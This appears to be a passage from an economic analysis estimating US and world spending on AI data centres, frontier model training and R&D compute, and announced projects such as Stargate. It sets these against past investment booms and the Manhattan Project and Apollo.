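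Van Nieuwerburgh next estimates how much capacity developers will build. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that the paper assumes developers will finish 182.8 gigawatts of new US capacity from 2025 to 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later. The paper also assumes they will never complete the other 226.9 gigawatts, or 43% of the pipeline.

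At $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity finished by 2032 costs $7.5 trillion. The paper's total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion because it includes another $2.8 trillion spent on projects still under construction at the end of 2032. That $2.8 trillion is nearly three-fifths of what those projects will eventually cost. The total averages about $1.29 trillion a year. The paper gives this as 3.63% of GDP, which implies average US GDP of about $35.5 trillion over the period.

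Annual spending starts well below this average and rises steeply. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent just over $400 billion on capex worldwide in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. If US AI investment in those two years was about the same size, roughly $9.1 trillion remains for 2027–2032. That is $1.5 trillion a year, or about 4.1% of GDP if the economy grows by 4% a year in dollar terms. Goldman Sachs's rate of $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027 would be close to that level.

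### Which assumptions carry the result

The March draft shows how much the result depends on the amount of construction. In it, Van Nieuwerburgh used the same $8.2 billion campus and assumed that US capacity would grow by 200 gigawatts, which gave a total of $8.2 trillion and an average of 2.8% of GDP. By September he expected developers to finish fewer gigawatts by 2032, but the share rose to 3.63% because of the $2.8 trillion for projects that finish after 2032.

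Applying other assumptions to the September figures gives these averages.

| Changed assumption | Average share of US GDP, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Count only projects finished by 2032 | 2.6% |
| Developers finish 50 gigawatts less by 2032 | 2.9% |
| Computing equipment costs 20% less | 3.1% |
| GDP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, as in the March draft | 3.5% |
| Owners replace the servers in 40 gigawatts of capacity once | 4.0% |

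Construction speed is the assumption most open to doubt. The United States has about 57 gigawatts of data centre capacity (Schneider 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). Finishing 183 gigawatts in eight years means adding about 23 gigawatts a year, two-fifths of current capacity. In March, only 36 gigawatts were under construction. If each campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 households, the new data centres would use as much as about 156 million households, more than the country has.

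Van Nieuwerburgh names electricity as the tightest constraint, because grid connections and permits can take several years. Schneider reports that some localities have become more reluctant to host data centres, which could slow construction further. The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections also raised the prospect of tighter rules, though Goldman Sachs considers the risk to AI investment limited, according to Reuters.

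Computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost, so its price matters nearly as much. The model assumes a single generation of Nvidia racks, though companies will probably buy several generations over the period. It also assumes that every gigawatt costs as much as one at an AI campus. If a quarter of the capacity finished by 2032 served ordinary computing, with equipment at half the price, the average would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

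Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion total appears to count each gigawatt once, although servers bought in 2025 or 2026 may need replacing before 2032. New computing equipment costs about $28 billion per gigawatt, so refitting 40 gigawatts would add about $1.1 trillion. Spending could therefore exceed $10.3 trillion, but even reaching that figure would require the power industry to keep up with the fastest expansion of data centres in history.

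### AI and earlier investment booms

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the projected AI build-out would take a larger share of US GDP than canals, railways, electrification, interstate highways or telecoms did. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, reports that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies (those that many industries use) peaked at 2–5% of GDP, and that AI is "comfortably within the historical range".

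Van Nieuwerburgh and Goldman Sachs disagree mainly because Van Nieuwerburgh uses the average over a whole boom, including the slower years at the start and end, while Goldman Sachs uses the peak. In the telecoms boom, the average was about half the peak. Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1996–2003 is 1.1% of GDP. In an earlier article, Goldman Sachs estimated that hyperscalers would need to spend $700 billion in 2026, about 2.2% of US GDP, to match the telecoms peak.

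Goldman Sachs also compared a smaller AI figure with the historical range. In August it expected AI investment to reach 2.8% of US GDP in 2028, the last year of its forecasts. Van Nieuwerburgh's average covers years up to 2032, when he expects spending to be much higher.

The bank's newer figures weaken its August conclusion. A rate of nearly 4% at the end of 2027 is within the 2–5% range, but in the upper half and rising. Hyperscalers' capex has passed the $700 billion mark, though that total is worldwide and includes some non-AI spending. AI investment inside the United States, at $581 billion in the August estimate, was still below the telecoms peak.

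The historical averages are themselves uncertain. They changed considerably between Van Nieuwerburgh's two drafts.

| Boom | March draft | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | below railways |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | below railways |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | just over 1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
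| AI (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

In six months the highway figure fell by about a third and the telecoms figure rose by more than a third. AI ranks first in both drafts, but in March it led railways by only 0.4 percentage points.

The railway comparison is also uneven. In an October interview with Brookings, reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway share may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, which are the nearest equivalent to locomotives because they do the work the infrastructure supports. Without computing equipment, AI investment would average about 1.15% of GDP, half the railway figure. The AI build-out may therefore be the largest of these booms in total spending but is probably smaller than the railways in buildings and other fixed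 infrastructure.

Van Nieuwerburgh also compares finished booms with a forecast. If the AI boom ended in 2028, its average would be far below 3.6%, and it might rank behind the railways. Both comparisons support a more modest conclusion. AI is already among the largest investment booms in American history, but it will become the largest by share of GDP only if spending keeps rising for several more years.

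### What earlier booms left behind

The railway and telecom booms both ended in crashes. The journalist Derek Thompson published an interview about the transcontinental railways that describes severe crashes in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, most of which began in the railway industry. The government supported the transcontinental railways from the start with loans and land grants, partly to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. Private companies pay for most of the AI build-out, so investors would bear more of the first losses in a crash.

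Much of what these booms built outlasted the companies that went bankrupt. New owners kept running trains on the railway lines. The telecoms crash left a large amount of optical fibre unused, which internet companies could later rent or buy cheaply. The original investors lost money, but later users benefited from infrastructure that nobody would have built on that scale if forecasts had been more cautious.

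AI spending would leave less lasting infrastructure per dollar than past investment booms. If the cost shares of the typical campus hold for the whole $10.3 trillion, about $7 trillion would go into computing equipment and $3.3 trillion into buildings and power. Grid connections and substations can last for decades and serve other industries. Chips lose their value much faster because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that loans backed by AI chips are riskier than loans backed by aircraft because chips have a shorter useful life.

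How much money a slowdown would waste therefore depends on when and how it began. Companies that delay buying chips lose little except time and can buy better ones later, but they lose more if they must stop halfway through construction, because a half-finished data centre earns nothing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that developers will have $2.8 trillion tied up in unfinished projects at the end of 2032. If governments announced a limit early, developers could finish existing sites and start fewer new ones.

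### Reconciling the US shares

Goldman Sachs's two figures for 2027, 2.5% and nearly 4% of US GDP, differ partly because the bank raised its forecast between August and November. If the United States keeps its August share of world AI investment, 58%, the newer world total of $1.8 trillion implies about $1.05 trillion of US investment in 2027, or 3.1% of GDP. The November series also covers more kinds of spending. *The AI spending boom just got bigger*, an article on an earlier version of that forecast, lists software, research and development, and power infrastructure as well as chips and data centres. This wider coverage probably explains most of the difference between 3.1% and the 3.4% that companies would spend over the whole of 2027. The remaining difference, between 3.4% and nearly 4%, comes from using the rate at the end of the year instead of the year's total.

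Coverage also affects estimates for 2026. *The AI spending boom just got bigger* gives an annual rate of $650 billion for the first quarter, and the November outlook gives a rate of just over $900 billion at the end of the year. If spending rose steadily between the two, the 2026 total would be about $775 billion, or 2.4% of GDP, compared with 1.8% in the August estimate.

| Share of US GDP | Source | Period | Coverage | Method |
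|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2026 | AI investment located in the United States, $581 billion | Company capex, mostly above its 2022 level, divided by project location |
| 2.5% | Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2027 | Same as above | Extrapolation from the 2026 estimate |
| 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | Average for 2025–2032 | Buildings, power and computing equipment for new US data centres | Projected gigawatts multiplied by building cost, including part of the cost of projects finished after 2032 |
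| Nearly 4% | Goldman Sachs, November 2026, reported by Reuters | End of 2027 | AI hardware and intellectual property, including software and research | Forecast spending at an annual rate |

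## How much goes into training frontier models

The final training run of any one frontier model costs well under 1% of AI investment in 2026. Most of the rest goes to experiments, inference, and computing largely unrelated to frontier models.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips used.

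| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second estimate of 1.64 million chips, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors.

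The five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but only 12–16 million were running because new chips take months to install. The labs therefore used roughly 38–51% of the world's working AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half.

Much of the rest belongs to the same parent companies. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its machine-learning compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Smaller AI developers also use some of the rest, as do companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download.

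### Pricing a training run

A developer that rents its chips can price a run like this:

Cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour + staff

A developer that owns its chips counts depreciation instead of rent:

Cost = hardware price × (length of run ÷ useful life) + electricity + staff

Suppose a developer uses Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus for one 100-day training run. The campus has 1,170 racks of 72 chips each, about 84,000 chips in all. The useful lives, electricity price and staff costs below are assumptions.

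| Cost to an owner | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion × 100 days ÷ 5 years | $307 million |
| Buildings and power infrastructure | $2.6 billion × 100 days ÷ 20 years | $36 million |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts × 2,400 hours × $70 per megawatt-hour | $34 million |
| Staff | 200 people × $1 million a year × 100 days | $55 million |
| Total | | about $430 million |

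The total depends most on the useful life of the chips. If they last three years instead of five, it rises to about $640 million. Doubling the price of electricity adds only $34 million.

OpenAI's budget gives a rough 2026 price for the rental method. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold during the year, so it would average about 3.8 million H100-equivalents. Dividing $50 billion by that number and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which probably explains most of the fall.

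Each chip in the example equals about 2.5 H100s, so it rents for about $3.80 an hour. At that rate, the run costs about $770 million, or $820 million with staff. This is nearly twice the owner's cost because rent also covers the cloud company's interest, repairs, idle chips and profit.

A developer that needs chips at short notice pays more. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second one. Attributing the whole payment to the first site gives an upper limit of about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, the example run would cost $2.9 billion, or 0.3% of AI investment in 2026.

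The $8.2 billion cost of a training campus is therefore a poor guide to the cost of one model. The run in the example uses up only about a twentieth of that amount, and the developer can use the same chips for other work afterwards.

### The largest runs and their growth

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) measures investment in the largest training run by the purchase price of the computing equipment. That price has grown about threefold a year, while the compute used has grown 4.6-fold a year. Better chips and longer runs account for the difference, a factor of about 1.5 a year.

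If these trends continue, the largest run in 2030 will use equipment that costs $200 billion. The figure is $30 billion in Epoch AI's conservative scenario and $1 trillion in its aggressive one. If the $200 billion cluster lasts five years, a 100-day run would use up about $11 billion of its value.

Working backwards from $200 billion at threefold growth gives about $2.5 billion of equipment for the largest run in 2026. But in 2025 developers were already building clusters that cost around $10 billion. If the largest run of 2026 used $2.5–10 billion of equipment, and its other costs were in proportion to the example, the run would cost about $0.4–1.5 billion at OpenAI's rental price.

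The compute used in final training runs has grown less regularly than this trend suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because it ran more experiments. In May 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the compute used in the largest language-model runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, but said it had little data on closed models after early 2025.

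### Final runs, experiments and inference

The most detailed breakdown of a lab's compute covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest, which includes trial runs that prepare for a final run, went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models write) and basic research.

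| Use of compute | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | included below | included below |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | about $8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |

The OpenAI totals are the cloud bills that Epoch AI collected from press reports. The 2024 inference figure is the total minus R&D, and the 2025 figures use Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split between R&D and inference. Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from press reports and calculated inference spending from the company's profit margin.

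The 10% share for final runs comes from one company in one year, although Epoch AI reports that experiments also outweigh final runs at other labs. If that share still holds, a rule that limited only final runs would leave about 90% of R&D compute unrestricted. Epoch AI also points out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost, because it could skip the leader's failed experiments.

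Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending have no separate category for safety research, only R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs. If safety research used 5% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, that compute would have cost about $400 million. The real share could be several times higher or lower. It also depends on what counts as safety research, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making a product. Monitoring a finished model for misuse adds to inference costs rather than R&D costs.

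### What Anthropic's filing adds

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A November amendment added the third quarter, when the cost was $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. This expense covers more than serving customers, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, which also gives the third-quarter figure.

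Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on compute under short-term commitments. It said this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the premium was 50%, the same compute would have cost about $1.7 billion less under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's spending therefore probably grew faster than its use of compute.

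The filing also shows that Anthropic spent less on inference per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 than in 2025, when it spent about 60 cents. At the 2025 rate, its $33.2 billion of revenue in those nine months would have required $19.9 billion of inference, but its entire compute bill was $18.8 billion.

| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | Inference, first nine months of 2026 | Left for R&D | R&D share of compute |
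|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $6.6 billion | $12.2 billion | 65% |
| 30 cents | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion | 47% |
| 40 cents | $13.3 billion | $5.5 billion | 29% |

The costs per dollar in the table are assumptions. R&D used 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's, so 30–65% is a reasonable range for its share in 2026.

### Why the boundary is blurred

A lab could use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the working day and run experiments at night. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The split between R&D and inference can therefore change from hour to hour without anyone buying or selling equipment.

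Some research also involves running models. To make synthetic data, a lab runs a finished model and collects its output. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, so much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. Both uses of compute are technically inference, but they belong in the R&D budget because their purpose is to make a better model.

Accounting choices also affect the split. Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and counts all the revenue as its own. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used when it sold access to OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI, that compute may have equalled up to 25% of OpenAI's own. Including it would lower OpenAI's R&D share in 2025 from about 50% to 40%, although OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research.

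Even when research and inference use separate chips, inference revenue helps pay for research, and research produces the models that customers will pay for next year. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned just over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. A limit on frontier training could therefore also reduce investment in inference, if investors expected older models to attract fewer customers. A limit on inference would leave less money for research.

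### Frontier R&D as a share of world GDP

One way to estimate the share is to add up what the five labs' compute costs in 2026:

1. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion.
2. Anthropic will spend $29 billion if its fourth-quarter bill equals the third, or $36 billion if the bill grows by the same percentage again.
3. The other three labs had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's spending per unit, their compute would have cost about $30 billion that year. This becomes $60 billion in 2026 if spending doubles, $90 billion if it triples like OpenAI's, and $120 billion if it quadruples.
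4. R&D takes 30–65% of the total.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs' compute costs | $140 billion | $170 billion | $205 billion |
| R&D share | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Frontier R&D compute | $42 billion | $85 billion | $133 billion |
| Share of world GDP | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.10% |

If final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute, all the final runs at these labs cost about $8.5 billion, or 0.007% of world GDP.

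The largest uncertainty is the R&D share. If total costs are $170 billion, R&D compute is $51 billion at a 30% share and $111 billion at a 65% share. If the share is fixed at half, R&D compute varies only from $70 billion to $103 billion across the range of total costs.

The estimate leaves out staff costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for that quarter. After compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, about $5.7 billion remains for everything else, including sales and administration. If a third of this went to research staff, their cost would add almost 40% to an R&D compute bill of $4.9 billion. The same percentage increase at all five labs would raise the central estimate to 0.09% of world GDP. Counting frontier research at other companies, including Chinese developers,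 would raise it further.

Another method starts from total AI investment, about 0.78% of world GDP. It assumes that new chips will be split among uses in the same proportions as existing ones. If the five labs use 44% of AI compute, the middle of the earlier range, and half of that goes to R&D, then frontier R&D accounts for 22% of AI investment. That is about $220 billion, or 0.17% of world GDP, with a range of 0.09–0.26%.

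This result is more than twice the first central estimate because capex counts the full price of new chips at once. In a fast-growing industry, capex far exceeds the cost of using existing equipment. The lower estimate is the better guide to the current cost of frontier R&D, and the higher one to how much construction depends on that R&D.

Both shares could rise quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's each year, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Frontier R&D could then take a larger share of world GDP even if total AI investment stayed flat.

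Once the labs use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require capex to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $4 trillion in 2029, or about 2.7% of world GDP if the world economy grows by 5% a year in dollar terms. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically.

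## Announced AGI projects and what has been built

Many of the largest sums in the debate over AI spending come from announcements rather than financial accounts. These announcements are about plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, or the compute that companies think AGI will need. An announced sum may be cash, a contract, an option to buy more later, a guarantee that pays out only if someone else defaults, or just an ambition. By late 2026, companies had finished only a small part of what they promised in the best-known announcements, though several very large sites were under construction.

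### Stargate's $500 billion

In January 2025 OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank took financial responsibility, and the first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The announcement did not give the size of any funder's contribution, so it did not show that the full $500 billion had been committed.

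Six months later the new company had not made a deal to build any data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. Construction went ahead anyway, mostly with other companies' money. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity. Oracle is due to own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at two. "Stargate" now refers to OpenAI's data centre programme rather than a $500 billion fund.

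The only Stargate site in operation is in Abilene, Texas. Builders began clearing land there in mid-2024, months before the announcement, so the $500 billion includes a project that was already under way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the cost of the finished buildings from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings:

| Date | Buildings in operation | Estimated cost |
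|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | $31.2 billion |

Oracle confirmed the first six buildings in September. Epoch AI inferred the last two from the pace of construction, so about a quarter of the $31.2 billion is less certain.

The other sites are less advanced. The site in Milam County, Texas, had no computing power online in July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a final cost of $32.5 billion. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Shackelford County, Texas, construction was well under way by October, and in November the state approved 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines to power the campus, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's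 … Gas Power Plant*. The developer's earlier permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

If the backers had spent $500 billion evenly over four years, they would have spent about $220 billion by November 2026. Abilene's finished buildings cost 14% of that. Actual spending is higher than 14%, because money has also gone into the other sites, which do not yet provide any computing power.

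### OpenAI's changing totals

The largest figure linked to OpenAI comes from a February 2024 Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was seeking investors for a chip-making project that could need $5–7 trillion. Seven trillion dollars is almost four times Goldman Sachs's estimate of all AI investment since 2022. Even spread over ten years, it would be about 0.5% of world GDP a year. The figure is also the least well supported, because the newspaper relied on an unnamed source and neither Altman nor OpenAI announced a fund of that size, so a spending forecast should leave it out.

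In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", as quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. In January, Senator Warren's office (2026) used firmer wording, writing that OpenAI "has committed" to spending nearly that amount. OpenAI has since given investors several other totals. The yearly averages below assume that the plans ending in 2030 cover five years, and the shares use 2026 GDP.

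| Date | Total | Period | Average per year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion | 0.14% |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | $120 billion | 0.09% |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | to 2030 | $150 billion | 0.12% |
| July 2026, private presentation | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion | 0.13% |

OpenAI presented the February figure as a more moderate target, and Estrada (2026) described it as a maximum in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*. The total fell by 57%, but the yearly average fell by only 31% because the period was shorter. By July the average was almost back to its November level. Hess (2026) reported the $750 billion figure in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. According to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's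 deck says $856bn*, the $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal and that the Financial Times obtained. Stan warns that the presentation covers "computing power and infrastructure" while the February target covered only compute, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

All of these are plans. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which leaves about $800 billion of the July plan for the next four years, or about $200 billion a year, four times the 2026 rate. The presentation projects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the whole period, far less than the planned $856 billion in compute spending, because OpenAI expects customers to pay for part of the compute and partners to finance much of the construction.

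The $1.4 trillion also contains overlaps. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* lists both a $300 billion partnership with Oracle and the $500 billion Stargate project as part of the total. But Oracle is building Stargate sites, and OpenAI's payments to Oracle will cover the chips there. If Altman's total counts both in full, removing the overlap would lower it to about $1.1 trillion. The same money appears again in Oracle's accounts. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* names Stargate as the main reason Oracle's backlog of contracted sales surged.

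An announced investment can shrink considerably before any money is paid, as Nvidia's deals with OpenAI show. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but the plan was reduced to a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI can use the $30 billion to buy Nvidia chips, so adding the stake to the cost of the chips would count the same money twice.

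In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its size as 10 gigawatts, while *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives 8 gigawatts, with a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for the project but cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. Nvidia invested $1.5 billion in cash in SB Energy, and it pays under the guarantee only if the deal goes wrong.

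### Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta

Forlini reports that Anthropic's plans for compute total up to $567 billion. Spread over ten years, this would be $57 billion a year, well above the $29–36 billion that Anthropic is likely to spend on compute in 2026. Most of the total therefore depends on future growth.

Anthropic nevertheless has more finished capacity at its two main sites than OpenAI has at Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic shares with Amazon, at $39.3 billion in October 2026. The cost of Lake Mariner, which runs on Google's chips, rose from $1.6 billion to $8 billion in a single step at the end of that month. Together the two sites cost about 50% more than Abilene.

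Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) analysed Anthropic's compute commitments and found that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. If all its electricity came from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would be using about 9 gigawatts continuously. New Carlisle and Lake Mariner now have about 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment between them.

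SpaceX, which owns the former xAI business, plans to spend more than $74 billion on two campuses, one of 6 gigawatts in Arizona and one at Starbase, Texas. Sean (2026) reported in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* that both sites face public votes on 9 December, and that SpaceX still needs a permit and a power contract. The sum looks too small, because the Arizona site alone would cost about $246 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. Its buildings and power infrastructure would cost $78 billion without computing equipment, so the pledge probably leaves out most of the chips or covers only an early stage.

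Meta pays for much of its construction itself, so its plans turn into reported capex sooner. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI forecasts that Hyperion, Meta's largest project, will reach about 5 million H100-equivalents, five times Abilene's capacity, but that its first phase won't open until January 2028. Two smaller Meta sites, in Los Lunas and Aiken, had a combined $9.4 billion of working capacity by early November 2026.

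### From a headline to a yearly share of GDP

Anyone can turn an announcement into a yearly share of GDP in four steps:

1. Divide the total by the number of years it covers.
2. Count each deal from one side only. Use either the builder's capex or the customer's rent.
3. Split the project into parts and multiply each part's cost by the chance that someone will finance and finish it on time. Finished parts count in full, and parts without a site or a contract count as zero.
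4. Divide the result by one year's GDP.

The formula is:

Yearly share = sum of (cost of part × chance of completion) ÷ (years × GDP)

For Stargate, the first step gives $125 billion a year, or 0.10% of world GDP. Adding the $300 billion Oracle contract would raise this to 0.16% if the contract covered the same four years, but the second step excludes it.

The third step needs a cost for each site. Abilene cost $31.2 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or $26 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI projects only a slightly higher cost per gigawatt for Milam. Five other sites with a combined 8.1 gigawatts are under construction. The seventh, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory, and satellite images from April showed no large-scale data centre construction there. The 75% chance used below is an assumption.

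| Part of Stargate | Full cost | Chance of completion by the end of 2028 | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | $31 billion | 100% | $31 billion |
| Five sites under construction | $211 billion | 75% | $158 billion |
| Rest of the $500 billion | $258 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $500 billion | | $189 billion |

Spending $189 billion over four years works out to $47 billion a year, or 0.04% of world GDP and 0.15% of US GDP. This is less than 40% of the headline rate.

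The estimate depends most on the cost per gigawatt. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, the five unfinished sites would cost $332 billion, and the yearly share of world GDP would rise to 0.05%. If the sites were built at the lower cost but finished two years late, the share would fall to 0.025%. The first phase of the new Ohio campus could add about $110 billion to OpenAI's programme, though much of that may be spent after 2028.

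There are good reasons to discount sites already under construction. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Lordstown has banned future data centres. The governor-elect of Texas, which has three of the seven sites, said during her campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. Funding is also less certain than it was. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

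A cancelled plan doesn't always reduce world AI spending. After OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the project still counts as AI investment even though it is no longer part of Stargate. Adding up the discounts for individual companies could therefore overstate the fall in the industry's spending.

### Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

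People often describe AGI spending as many times larger than the cost of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The multiple depends on whether the comparison uses total cost or share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives figures for both. The figures in 2026 prices below are based on the assumption that US prices have risen by half since 2008.

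| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years | 14 years |
| Total cost in 2008 prices | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Total cost in 2026 prices | $33 billion | $147 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

These figures give very different multiples for AI:

| AI spending | Total compared with Manhattan | Total compared with Apollo | Yearly share of US GDP | Share compared with the 0.4% peak |
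|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, $31 billion | 0.9 times | 0.2 times | 0.07% (2026) | 0.2 times |
| Stargate as announced, $500 billion | 15 times | 3.4 times | 0.39% | 1.0 times |
| OpenAI's $1.4 trillion | 42 times | 9.5 times | 0.55% | 1.4 times |
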